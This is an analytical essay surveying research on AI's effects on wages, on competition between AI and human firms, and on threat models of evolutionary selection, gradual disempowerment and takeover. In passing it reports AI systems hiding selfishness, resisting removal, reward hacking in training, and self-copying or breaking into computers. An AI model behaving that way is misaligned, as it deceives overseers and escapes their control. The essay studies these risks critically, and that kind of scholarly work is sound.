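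Wages in Restrepo's model can also follow either a smooth path or a jagged one. If compute is the main constraint, firms automate a worker's last remaining task only when the worker's wage has risen to the cost of the compute that would replace them. Wages dip at times, but total pay keeps rising. If the main constraint is knowing how to automate a task, and compute is plentiful, wages can drop suddenly when someone discovers how. Restrepo thinks the actual transition could combine the two.

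### Work that only people can do

All these results assume that AI can replace people in every job. Restrepo defends this assumption even for therapists. He asks whether you would still insist on a human when an AI that always had time for you, knew you perfectly and never got tired might help you more. Some people surely would. If customers care that a human is doing the work, no amount of compute can replace that worker.

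Suppose people always spend 5% of their income on services that only a human can provide. If AI makes the economy a hundred times larger and the labour share falls from 60% to 5%, total wages still rise about eightfold. This is the best argument for Smith's expensive haircuts, and it holds even if compute is abundant. But people would have to keep spending the same share of their growing incomes on services from humans, even when very good imitations cost almost nothing.

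Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, build a model in which some workers are irreplaceable. They divide workers into three groups:

- **Substitutable workers**, such as customer service staff and routine coders, do tasks that AI can also do, but can help to build AI as well.
- **Complementary workers**, such as machine learning engineers, are needed to build AI and also have useful skills elsewhere.
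- **Final goods-specific workers**, such as doctors, teachers and managers, use AI but neither build it nor compete with it.

As AI becomes more productive, the pay of the last group rises in line with total output, and the pay of complementary workers rises faster. The pay of substitutable workers falls because it has to match the falling price of the AI that could replace them. These workers move into work that AI doesn't do rather than becoming unemployed. If both kinds of labour matter equally in building AI, the equations imply that each doubling of AI's productivity quadruples the ratio of a complementary worker's pay to a substitutable worker's. This ratio doesn't depend on how many workers of each kind there are.

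Jackson and Kanik show that taxes on the winners could leave everyone better off, because output grows throughout. But the model largely assumes that doctors and engineers will do well. If AI learned to do their jobs too, they would join the substitutable workers, and nothing in the model shows that this can't happen. In Smith's example of the medical appointment, a future AI has learned to do a doctor's job.

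### Teams of people and teams of machines

Most of these models compare a machine with a worker, but firms employ teams. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) of Google DeepMind ask how people would fare if machines could form their own firms. They describe their results as possible scenarios within a theoretical model, not forecasts.

The main example from Imas and colleagues has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. Because the product needs both skills, and a weakness in one holds back the other, a coder working alone has an overall competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers reaches 5. An AI that beats every individual in the economy on this overall measure can therefore still lose to a team of people. Imas and colleagues call the team's advantage mosaic intelligence.

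Coordination, the ability to work well with others, determines how large a firm should be. If the average coordination score in a firm is $\bar{y}_*$, the number of workers that gives the highest output per worker is

$$m^*=\frac{1.75}{1-\bar{y}_*}-1$$

The best firm size is six workers at a score of 0.75, which the coders and writers have, and 174 at a score of 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows.

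The table shows what people earn as AI improves, as a multiple of the cost of running one copy of the AI. People can get 0.25 times that cost without working for any firm.

| | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI as good as the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI better than everyone at coding and writing, with no change in coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Everyone is still working in the last row, but coders and writers earn 91% less than they did without AI. They used to be paid well because there were only twelve of them. AI firms can run any number of copies at the same cost per copy, so they expand until the price of the product falls to the cost of making it. Here anyone can buy more compute at the same price, whereas Smith assumes that compute is scarce, so its price rises as people find better uses for it.

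The fall in pay partly reflects the unit used to measure it. In the second row, seven AI copies working together make about five products each, so competition reduces the price of a product from 0.3 to about 0.2. Total human pay falls by about the same proportion, so it buys roughly as many products as before. People are worse off only if they need things that AI hasn't made cheaper, such as a place to live.

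If AI's coordination rises above 1, a single giant AI firm takes over the larger of the model's two markets. The coordinators, who had gained ground on the specialists, begin to lose their jobs. Coders and writers remain employed in a small specialised market even when AI is slightly better than everyone at everything, because they will work for much less than it costs to run an AI. Imas and colleagues don't say what would happen if AI improved further.

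Employment depends heavily on people's willingness to work for so little, and it becomes much more fragile when Imas and colleagues raise the amount people can get without a job from 0.25 to 1. In one scenario, AI gets better at coding and writing, and a firm with both human and AI workers gradually lets its specialists go. In another, AI gets better at coordination, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once when its coordination score reaches about 0.85, because firms made up entirely of AI can then undercut the human ones.

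### Signs in the labour market

So far, pay has risen as automation has spread. Smith notes that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, adjusted for inflation, and that new jobs have appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. But *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an introduction to a talk by Korinek, reports his view that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. It did so in the past because production couldn't expand without people. He expects that AI, too, will probably raise wages until automation passes some threshold, after which they would suddenly collapse.

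If he is right, we can infer very little from good wages today about wages after that threshold. In the example with ten tasks, wages were highest just before machines learned to do the last one.

The clearest early sign of harm is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported in 2025, using American payroll records, that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. More experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The effect was mainly on the number of jobs and much less on pay.

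This only partly fits Jackson and Kanik's model. The model predicts that workers whom AI can replace will lose while others gain, but through lower pay rather than lost jobs. In practice, firms may find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to cut anyone's salary. The data can't show that AI caused the whole decline, since firms also hire fewer young people for other reasons, such as higher interest rates.

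Imas and colleagues see no large effect on overall employment yet, but they point to smaller start-ups, fewer layers of management, and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. They attribute this pattern to AI systems having become very capable individually while still working together badly. They cite tests in which groups of language models failed on 41–87% of tasks, often because the models lost information when handing work over or didn't check it properly. If poor coordination is what protects human jobs, that protection could disappear quickly as AI systems get better at working together.

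The total number of jobs may therefore be a poor early warning. Restrepo's model suggests that a better one is how each worker's pay compares with the cost of the compute needed to do the same job. If compute is already cheaper but the worker is still employed, either AI can't do the whole job or the employer hasn't yet switched to it.

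## The argument that competition selects for AI over humans

Firms that keep their human workers after AI becomes cheaper may lose business to firms that don't. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, treats this kind of competition as natural selection. He argues that it will spread AI systems that act against human interests, even if many developers mean well.

He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. By "selfish" he means that they behave in ways that spread their own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mothers readier to mate. Lions that do this leave more offspring, so the behaviour spreads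 without any lion planning it.

### Lewontin's three conditions

According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, a population evolves by natural selection if it meets three conditions:

- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention:** later versions resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

None of these mentions genes, and Hendrycks's example is web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft now builds its own browser on the same technology as Chrome.

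He thinks AI will easily meet all three conditions. Companies, armies and individuals will adapt AI agents to different purposes, which creates variation. Developers reuse the code, data and designs of earlier systems, and rivals imitate whatever works, which counts as retention. Agents that are cheaper or more accurate will find more users. A firm that hands more decisions to AI may likewise grow faster, and its competitors may then copy it.

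Hendrycks also relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is an agent's level of the trait, $w$ is the number of copies it leaves, and $\Delta z$ is the difference between the agent and its copies. Bars mark averages. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes made during copying.

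Suppose half of all agents are willing to break rules ($z=1$), the other half aren't ($z=0$), and the rule-breakers leave 10% more copies. The first term is then 0.024, so the share of rule-breakers rises from 50% to 52.4%. But if developers correct 5% of the rule-breakers' copies, the second term is −0.026, and the share falls to 49.8%. At that rate the share eventually levels off at 45%. If developers corrected 10% of the rule-breakers' copies, the trait would die out. So Lewontin's conditions can all hold while a selfish trait becomes rarer.

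### Why selfish traits might spread

Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI only not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and it can also take illegal shortcuts that look profitable. Hendrycks expects agents like this to outperform more scrupulous ones.

This depends on the penalties. If a shortcut earns 10 and carries a 5% chance of a fine of 100, it is worth 5 on average. If the fine is 300, the shortcut loses 5 on average, so being willing to take it brings no advantage. Customers might also pay more for an agent they could trust with their bank account.

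Self-preservation could spread in a similar way. An AI system that is hard to remove from a company's daily operations is more likely to be running next year than one that is easy to remove. This doesn't require the system to want to survive, or to have any goal that survival would serve. Gallow's objections to instrumental convergence concern what it would be rational for an agent to choose, so they don't apply here.

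Evolution has also produced a good deal of cooperation, mostly among relatives or between individuals who can return favours. Hendrycks argues that these mechanisms are unlikely to make AI systems altruistic towards people. An AI that surpassed humans at everything would not be related to them and might gain little from their favours.

He also expects this to happen quickly, because evolution depends on the number of generations rather than years, and millions of generations of AI could pass in one human lifetime. Even so, he calls his scenario speculative and far from certain, and says unprecedented global coordination could prevent it.

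### How quickly an advantage spreads

Hendrycks's title covers two kinds of competition, one in which selfish AI systems displace obedient ones and another in which AI displaces people. The second could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

For the second kind, suppose AI-run firms start with a share $x_0$ of a market, and in each period they grow by a fraction $s$ relative to all other firms. After $t$ periods their share $x_t$ satisfies

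$$\frac{x_t}{1-x_t}=\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}(1+s)^t$$

If they start at 1%, the ratio on the right is 1/99, so they reach half the market when $(1+s)^t=99$.

| Growth advantage per period | Periods to reach 50% | Periods to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 96 |
| 5% | 94 | 188 |
| 1% | 462 | 924 |
| None | Never | Never |

If each period is three months, AI-run firms that start with 1% of the market reach half of it in 12 years with a 10% advantage, and in about 115 years with a 1% advantage. Starting at 0.1% instead adds only about six years when the advantage is 10%.

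Any lasting advantage, however small, eventually gives AI-run firms nearly the whole market, but governments can take the advantage away. If AI-run firms have an advantage of $s$ and a tax or rule cuts the size they reach in each period by a fraction $\tau$, the ratio of their size to that of human-run firms is multiplied by $(1+s)(1-\tau)$ each period. The ratio stays constant when $\tau=s/(1+s)$, which is about 9.1% for an advantage of 10%. If a tax at this rate starts when AI-run firms hold 30% of the market, they stay at 30%. A higher tax makes their share shrink.

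But suppose the tax covers only 90% of the world market, and AI-run firms in the other 10% keep their advantage and can keep expanding. AI-run firms then reach half the world market after 72 periods instead of 48. A tax with gaps like this delays their growth, but restraining it permanently would require rival governments to agree.

A loss of market share also need not mean a loss of income or power. If the other firms grow by 2% a period, they will be about 2.6 times their original size by the time they have lost half the market. People may also own the AI-run firms. To infer disempowerment from lost market share, we need a further reason to think that the owners will lose control or that everyone else will lose the means to live.

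### Fitness maximisers and the production web

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how competition could remove what people value even from a thriving economy. In one scenario, people who have moved their minds onto computers gain an edge by handing over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until nothing conscious is left. In another, agents who spend time on love, humour, art and play lose out to agents who only work.

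The same arithmetic applies to agents as to firms. If agents who reinvest everything grow by 10% a period, and agents who spend a tenth of their gains on enjoying life grow by 9%, the first group's share of the total rises from 1% to half in about 500 periods. Those 500 periods may not take long if minds can copy themselves.

Bostrom didn't think this was bound to happen. He argued that avoiding it in the long run would take a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government. A singleton could use taxes and subsidies to change which ways of life succeed. His argument therefore depends on nobody being able to set rules for everyone.

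The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a more concrete version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, companies automate their management step by step, and the automated companies can deal with one another more quickly than with human-run firms. They form a "production web" that mines, manufactures and ships goods largely for its own members. Their boards can no longer follow what the companies are doing, but profits are excellent. Over time the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time people are sure of the danger, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

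Critch's story helps explain how automated companies could keep selling in a situation like Moravec's 1993 account, where warehouses fill up with goods that nobody can afford. They can sell to other automated companies as long as those companies keep buying. The story also doesn't require anyone to intend harm, because if one company refuses to automate, another takes its place.

But these companies have shareholders, who also need drinking water. If the AI managers did what the shareholders wanted, the managers could warn them and stop. So for the harm to continue, either the managers must mislead the shareholders or the shareholders must fail to act together. The second problem is familiar. If each of 1,000 owners can earn $100 from a factory that does $1 of damage to every owner, each gains $99 by running a factory. But if they all do, each earns $100 and suffers $1,000 of damage. Governments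 have often solved such problems by regulating pollution, though sometimes slowly, and the production web could leave them less time.

### Breeding and wild evolution

The main reply to Hendrycks is *The Selfish Machine?* by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024). They accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing dogs that attack people or not letting them breed, so aggression towards humans reduces a dog's fitness.

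Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which includes breeding, to show that AI will evolve by natural selection. He then predicts that AI will be selfish, but selfishness is typical of blind selection, where nobody chooses what survives. In an appendix, he sets the distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction is crucial to which traits evolve.

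Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is who controls reproduction. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5, whereas in the wild GPT-4 would have had to copy itself and compete. Boudry and Friederich add that engineers make large, deliberate changes, while changes in wild evolution are mostly small and random, and that companies borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent mix.

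These last differences are less reassuring than human control over selection. Borrowing lets a harmful but profitable feature spread faster than a gene could, and people can deliberately make harmful changes. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

Boudry and Friederich also consider AI systems that understand what developers are selecting for and hide their selfishness in order to be selected. They reply that such a system must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good answer to the claim that selection creates selfish AI from nothing. But selfishness could first appear by accident in training, and selection could then favour the systems that hid it best. Boudry and Friederich say their argument doesn't rule out catastrophes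 from deceptive AI that arise in other ways.

### Breeders who select for whatever sells

Even if people choose which systems to copy, they may not choose safe ones. Hendrycks thinks competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves, which made them more capable but harder to understand.

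Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer despite commercial competition. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers demand it. The security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

But a plane crash harms the airline's own customers, whereas an AI agent may harm people other than its buyer. If an agent saves its user $1,000 and costs strangers $5,000, the user still has a reason to buy it unless the law makes the user pay for the damage. Boudry and Friederich partly allow for this, because they expect competition to favour safety only where customers' preferences, regulation or liability reward it. They also accept that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, since it has many more uses and is harder to understand.

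In 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry took up the argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human control. They accept the distinction underlying the comparison with farm animals, but think the comparison gives false reassurance. (Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, is not the philosopher Vincent Müller who wrote about orthogonality with Cannon.)

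Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes several of their objections. Even if AI companies select for docility, social media platforms may later select for engagement, criminals for the ability to attack, and markets for fast release over safety. Anyone can copy and modify an open model cheaply, so no single breeder controls the selection.

Boudry replies that breeding by many separate people is still selective breeding. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties without any central plan, and breeders with different tastes have produced many kinds of dogs. This variety of aims makes it less likely that one selfish type will take over. If a company designs an AI to be addictive, the harm comes from the company's desire for profit, as it does with cigarettes.

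He is right that this isn't blind evolution, but that helps explain the harm more than it helps prevent it. Tobacco companies have always controlled their cigarettes, which have still killed a great many customers. The reply about variety is also weaker when all the breeders want the same thing. Dog owners differ over size and fur, but nearly every firm wants an AI that gets more done with less supervision.

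Müller and colleagues also worry that by selecting AI for cognitive ability, developers could close the intelligence gap that lets people control it. Selecting cattle for milk didn't make them harder to control. Boudry answers that chess computers have been far better than any grandmaster for years without becoming harder to control. But a chess computer evaluates only moves on a board. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned about their test, its scorer and the companies around it, so they are a better guide to how capable general systems might behave.

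That incident also shows how a breeder can select for a trait by mistake. OpenAI wanted agents that solved problems honestly, but found that a training run had reinforced elaborate cheating. Charles Darwin called something similar "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without planning the result. Competition makes such mistakes more likely if checking for them delays a release. A developer that notices the cheating can still correct it by retraining the model. Boudry cites an argument by Will Rinehart that companies are racing towards better alignment, since newer models score better on alignment tests. Those scores are some evidence that customers reward good behaviour, but they cover only behaviour that the tests can detect.

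Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that tests will miss rare disasters because they measure a system's behaviour and not its inner workings. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in every 10,000 tasks. It has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 test tasks, but over a million tasks in use it will fail about 100 times. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics. They did, but a dog with a hidden flaw could bite only the people near it, whereas a company may run millions of copies of one flawed model at once.

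### Systems that copy themselves

Both sides agree that blind evolution among AI systems would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich say that AI would "go feral", as some domestic animals do, if it began to reproduce without human supervision. If feral systems also varied and competed for computing time or money, they could evolve the traits that Hendrycks fears.

Small digital worlds already work this way. In the 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a program in which pieces of code copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processing time. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, shorter programs that copied themselves faster appeared first, followed by parasites, which used other programs to reproduce, and then by hyper-parasites and forms of immunity. Selection also produced cooperation, not only selfishness, and nobody had designed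 any of these behaviours.

Müller and colleagues think some current research is moving gradually towards such an ecosystem. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model produce a modified version, and tests the result. Boudry objects that this is selective breeding, because an agent's chance of leaving offspring depends mainly on its performance on coding tests that people chose. Judging by his description, his objection seems correct.

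In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or broke into other computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability, but say the ability makes uncontrolled evolution possible. To evolve, the copies would still need to differ in ways that their own copies inherit. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

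Feral AI could be difficult to remove. Müller and colleagues compare removing it to using antibiotics, which kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Any imperfect attempt to remove self-copying AI would favour the systems best at avoiding removal. They therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports, "absolute and complete".

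Boudry finds it plausible that AI will go feral at some point and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But he expects an arms race in which obedient AI systems hunt down the feral ones, not the end of the world. Computer viruses have evolved alongside defences for decades without a truly catastrophic result, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

Parasites may be the wrong comparison, because a parasite needs its host, while an AI that competed with people for land and energy wouldn't need them. Competitors sometimes eliminate one another, as in Moravec's example of the marsupials. Boudry concedes that humans drove several large animals to extinction, but says that those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas people would have domesticated AI on their side. His optimism therefore depends on the domesticated AI being loyal and at least roughly as capable as the feral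 AI.

The two might also stop being rivals. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes work by Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggesting that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, much as two microbes once merged to form complex cells. Selection would then act on the combination. Rainey and Hochberg call the idea speculative, and a merger wouldn't guarantee that people kept much say.

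### Substrate-needs convergence

Hendrycks, Bostrom and Critch all describe outcomes that people could in principle prevent. Defenders of "substrate-needs convergence" claim that nobody could. They argue that any AGI able to maintain itself would eventually cause the extinction of all humans, whatever its goals. Their argument has five premises:

1. A self-sufficient AGI would consist of a changing population of parts, both hardware and code.
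2. Parts wear out, so the AGI would have to run the mines, chemical plants and factories that replace them.
3. Parts whose effects on their surroundings help to maintain or copy them would become more common, even if nobody intended those effects.
4. Machines need different conditions from people. Computer hardware can tolerate, and its manufacture requires, temperatures and pressures that would kill a person.
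5. No control system could detect and correct all of these effects.

They conclude that the machines would gradually change Earth to suit themselves until people could no longer live on it.

The first two premises reasonably describe a machine economy that no longer needs human workers. Nothing like it exists today, so the argument provides no evidence about whether anyone will build one.

The third requires parts not only to wear out and be replaced, but also to differ, pass on their differences and spread at different rates. A factory that makes every chip from one checked design leaves little variation for selection to act on, and computers can copy code with very few errors. Bodies also limit competition among their own parts. A person's cells mutate and some multiply at the expense of others, yet most people live for decades before this kills them, if it ever does.

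Defenders reply that the comparison with a body fails. Evolution preserves an immune system because it helps its owner reproduce, whereas a system that protects humans would hold the machines back, so they expect selection to remove it. They also doubt that a more intelligent whole could always police its parts, since a single-celled parasite, *Toxoplasma*, can make a rat lose its fear of cats. This worry is serious if machines that neglect human safety can outgrow the others, but much weaker if the AGI aims to keep people alive and checks every new part for that purpose.

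The fourth premise shows that machines and people have different needs, but not that those needs conflict. Fish and birds need very different conditions but share the same planet. Machines and people would come into conflict only if machines kept expanding until they altered the places where people live.

The claim of inevitability depends mostly on the fifth premise. Suppose a harmful variant copies itself 5% faster than the rest, but inspectors find and destroy 10% of its copies. Each period, its numbers relative to the rest are multiplied by $1.05\times0.90=0.945$, so it dies out. If inspectors find only 1%, the multiplier is about 1.04, and it spreads. Control therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but variants that are hard to detect have an advantage, as antibiotic-resistant bacteria do.

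Those variants must also do enough damage to kill everyone, and damage on that scale is easier to notice. It might be prevented without tracing every cause, just as a thermostat can keep a room at 20°C without tracing every source of heat. Defenders of the argument accept that temperature and pressure are easy to measure, but say that countless subtler conditions are not. Yet protecting people would require watching only the conditions they depend on, such as the air, water and food supply.

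Noticing the damage might not be enough. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, and most countries took more than half a century to remove it. People who had already lost control of industry might see the danger clearly and be unable to do anything. But then the outcome would depend mostly on that loss of control, and proponents of the argument would have to show that it was unavoidable too.

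One defender of the argument estimates that the process would take less than 500 years, because machines could reuse existing code, make standardised parts and reproduce much faster than people. These are good reasons to expect it to be faster than the billions of years life took to evolve, but not to expect 500 years rather than 5,000 or 5 million.

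## How humans could lose influence without a takeover

Falling wages alone don't disempower people who can live on dividends or vote for public payments. The economic argument therefore needs its last two premises: that such income won't make up for lost wages for long, if at all, and that people whose work nobody needs will lose their influence too.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. People steer these systems deliberately as voters and consumers, but they also influence them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers because the systems depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI that replaced workers, taxpayers and soldiers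 would remove this influence, even if no AI system sought power and each one did what its user asked.

### Why rulers and firms have needed people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. Workers spend their wages on things that other people make, so most firms have to make what ordinary people want. If that income went to AI systems or a few owners, firms would produce for them instead. Strikes and refusals to work in an industry would also lose their force, because employers could use AI.

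The change could also reinforce itself. If students expect AI to take over a profession before they qualify, fewer will train for it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Machines might outbid people for land and energy, as Moravec feared, or people might become too small a market to be worth supplying. Suppose a fertiliser plant needs a million customers to cover its costs. If only half a million can still afford fertiliser, the plant may close, leaving them without fertiliser even though they could pay today's price.

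Culture has depended on people to pass on ideas, customs and stories. A movement that ruined its followers tended to die out as other communities outcompeted theirs, which limited the damage a harmful ideology could do. AI systems that create, spread and respond to culture could weaken this limit, because an idea could then thrive without benefiting people. AI systems could also test and refine propaganda much faster than people learn to resist it.

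An early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney. But this is weak evidence that culture can spread without people, since people's fascination with Sydney made it famous.

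Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that governments became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A state has a reason to build schools if it needs skilled workers, and to grant soldiers rights if it needs them to fight willingly. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Automated police might not refuse, and automated surveillance could help the state prevent a protest before it began.

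The loss of political influence is probably the most serious of the three, because a government that still answered to its citizens could use taxes and regulation to limit the other two.

### How one loss speeds the next

Kulveit and colleagues reply that these systems can also corrupt one another. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence governments and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI would have similar reasons to lobby against restrictions, and more money to do so as they grew.

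Even a successful remedy in one area can create a problem in another. If a government replaces lost wages with public payments, citizens depend on it for their income, and it no longer relies on their taxes. If it protects them from manipulative AI by regulating what they see and hear, it gains power over their opinions. Giving voters more direct control would restrain the government but also make it more exposed to whatever was shaping voters' views.

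How far this goes depends on how strong the links are. Suppose that losing a point of economic influence makes people lose half a point of political influence, and vice versa. An initial economic loss of 10 points then grows to about 13 and stops. If each point lost in one system led to a loss of more than a point in the other, the losses would continue until people had no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think the links exist, but don't measure them.

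Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they consider only feedback that makes things worse. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without much opposition, whereas people who expect to lose their livelihoods usually organise. Expectations can change events well in advance, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by people's anticipation of advanced AI, and thinks it could redirect or reverse the trend.

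This is a good reason to doubt any smooth path to disempowerment. But the public could lose a conflict, and conflict could speed up automation if governments came to see their own citizens as a threat. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still prevent disempowerment, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Andrew Critch, who described the production web, is more pessimistic. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result. This is his personal judgement, as nobody has the data to calculate the probability.

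### Oil states and the intelligence curse

Some governments already get much of their money from oil or minerals rather than from their citizens' work. Countries rich in these resources often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to have a similar effect. They argue that powerful institutions invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those institutions' hold on power. A government that got most of its money from taxing AI companies would gain little by educating its citizens or keeping them healthy.

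The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But resource wealth doesn't always have this effect. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Each had a single autocrat throughout. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

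Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats against the rulers. Autocrats who feared a revolt, as in Oman, provided public services to win support. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because such a government could detect most plots and put down an uprising with drones. They add that a ruler who grants benefits out of fear can withdraw them once the fear has passed.

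Norway is the most encouraging exception. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the best off in the world. The economist Steinar Holden points out that Norway already had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and a critical press when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti suggests that this matters, because most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not.

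Drago and Laine suggest watching for when state revenues start to resemble those of resource-rich countries. By their own figures, though, this would be a poor warning sign. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and mining about a third of the Congolese government's, yet the two countries have fared very differently.

This evidence is therefore more hopeful than the name "intelligence curse" implies, at least for countries that are democracies when AI takes over most work. But Norway still needed its people, because most of its revenue came from sources other than oil and it relied on human soldiers, officials and engineers. Drago and Laine expect AI to be a stronger curse than oil, both because oil states still need people and because oil eventually runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop the rest of the economy. No resource-rich state has ever been able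 to do without its population entirely, so neither Norway nor Equatorial Guinea shows how a state would act if it could.

Competition could also put pressure on governments that want to look after their people. Drago and Laine cite MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that states have to adopt whatever structure lets them survive against rivals. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could have weapons made from it, and this elite dominated the battlefield and society. Iron was common enough to equip whole armies, and power spread more widely, but armies of machines might concentrate it again. Even so, Drago and Laine reject the view that the curse is inevitable, and propose developing AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them.

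### Living on a small share

People who owned part of the AI economy could do very well without contributing anything. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2025) disputes the hope that humanity would become a class of rentiers, living on the returns from its capital.

People could be richer than they are now even if they kept only a tiny share of income. If the economy grew a thousandfold and humans received 1% of the income, they would have ten times as much as today. Supporting people who owned nothing would also require only a small tax. In an economy a hundred times larger than today's, a 1% tax would raise as much as the whole world now earns.

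But a small share of income buys much less of anything in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose humans have 1% of all income, and everyone, human or AI, spends the same fraction of their income on land. If all the land is for sale, humans end up with 1% of it. For eight billion people, that is less than 200 square metres each, smaller than a tennis court, although each person could afford ten times as many manufactured goods as before. Renters would be in the most danger, because people who already owned land wouldn't have to sell it and would get richer as its price rose.

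A small share also gives people little say in what the economy is for. In this case, AI systems or their owners would direct 99% of all spending. This is relative disempowerment. Whether it would be a catastrophe depends on how much it matters that humans steer civilisation as well as live well. The same question arises in Bales's example of humans who keep Earth but not the Milky Way.

### Who would own the machines

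The average could hide enormous differences between people. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to make inequality grow without limit, and don't see an obvious solution. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless wars or heavy taxes prevent it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

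Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about how capital accumulation affected inequality in the past. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less and workers became more valuable, which kept inequality from spiralling. Once machines can do the work themselves, extra capital can be used without extra workers, so accumulating it no longer limits inequality in this way.

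Ownership is already far more concentrated than income. The table shows who held American households' publicly traded stock in 2023.

| Households by wealth | Share of stock |
|---|---|
| Wealthiest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

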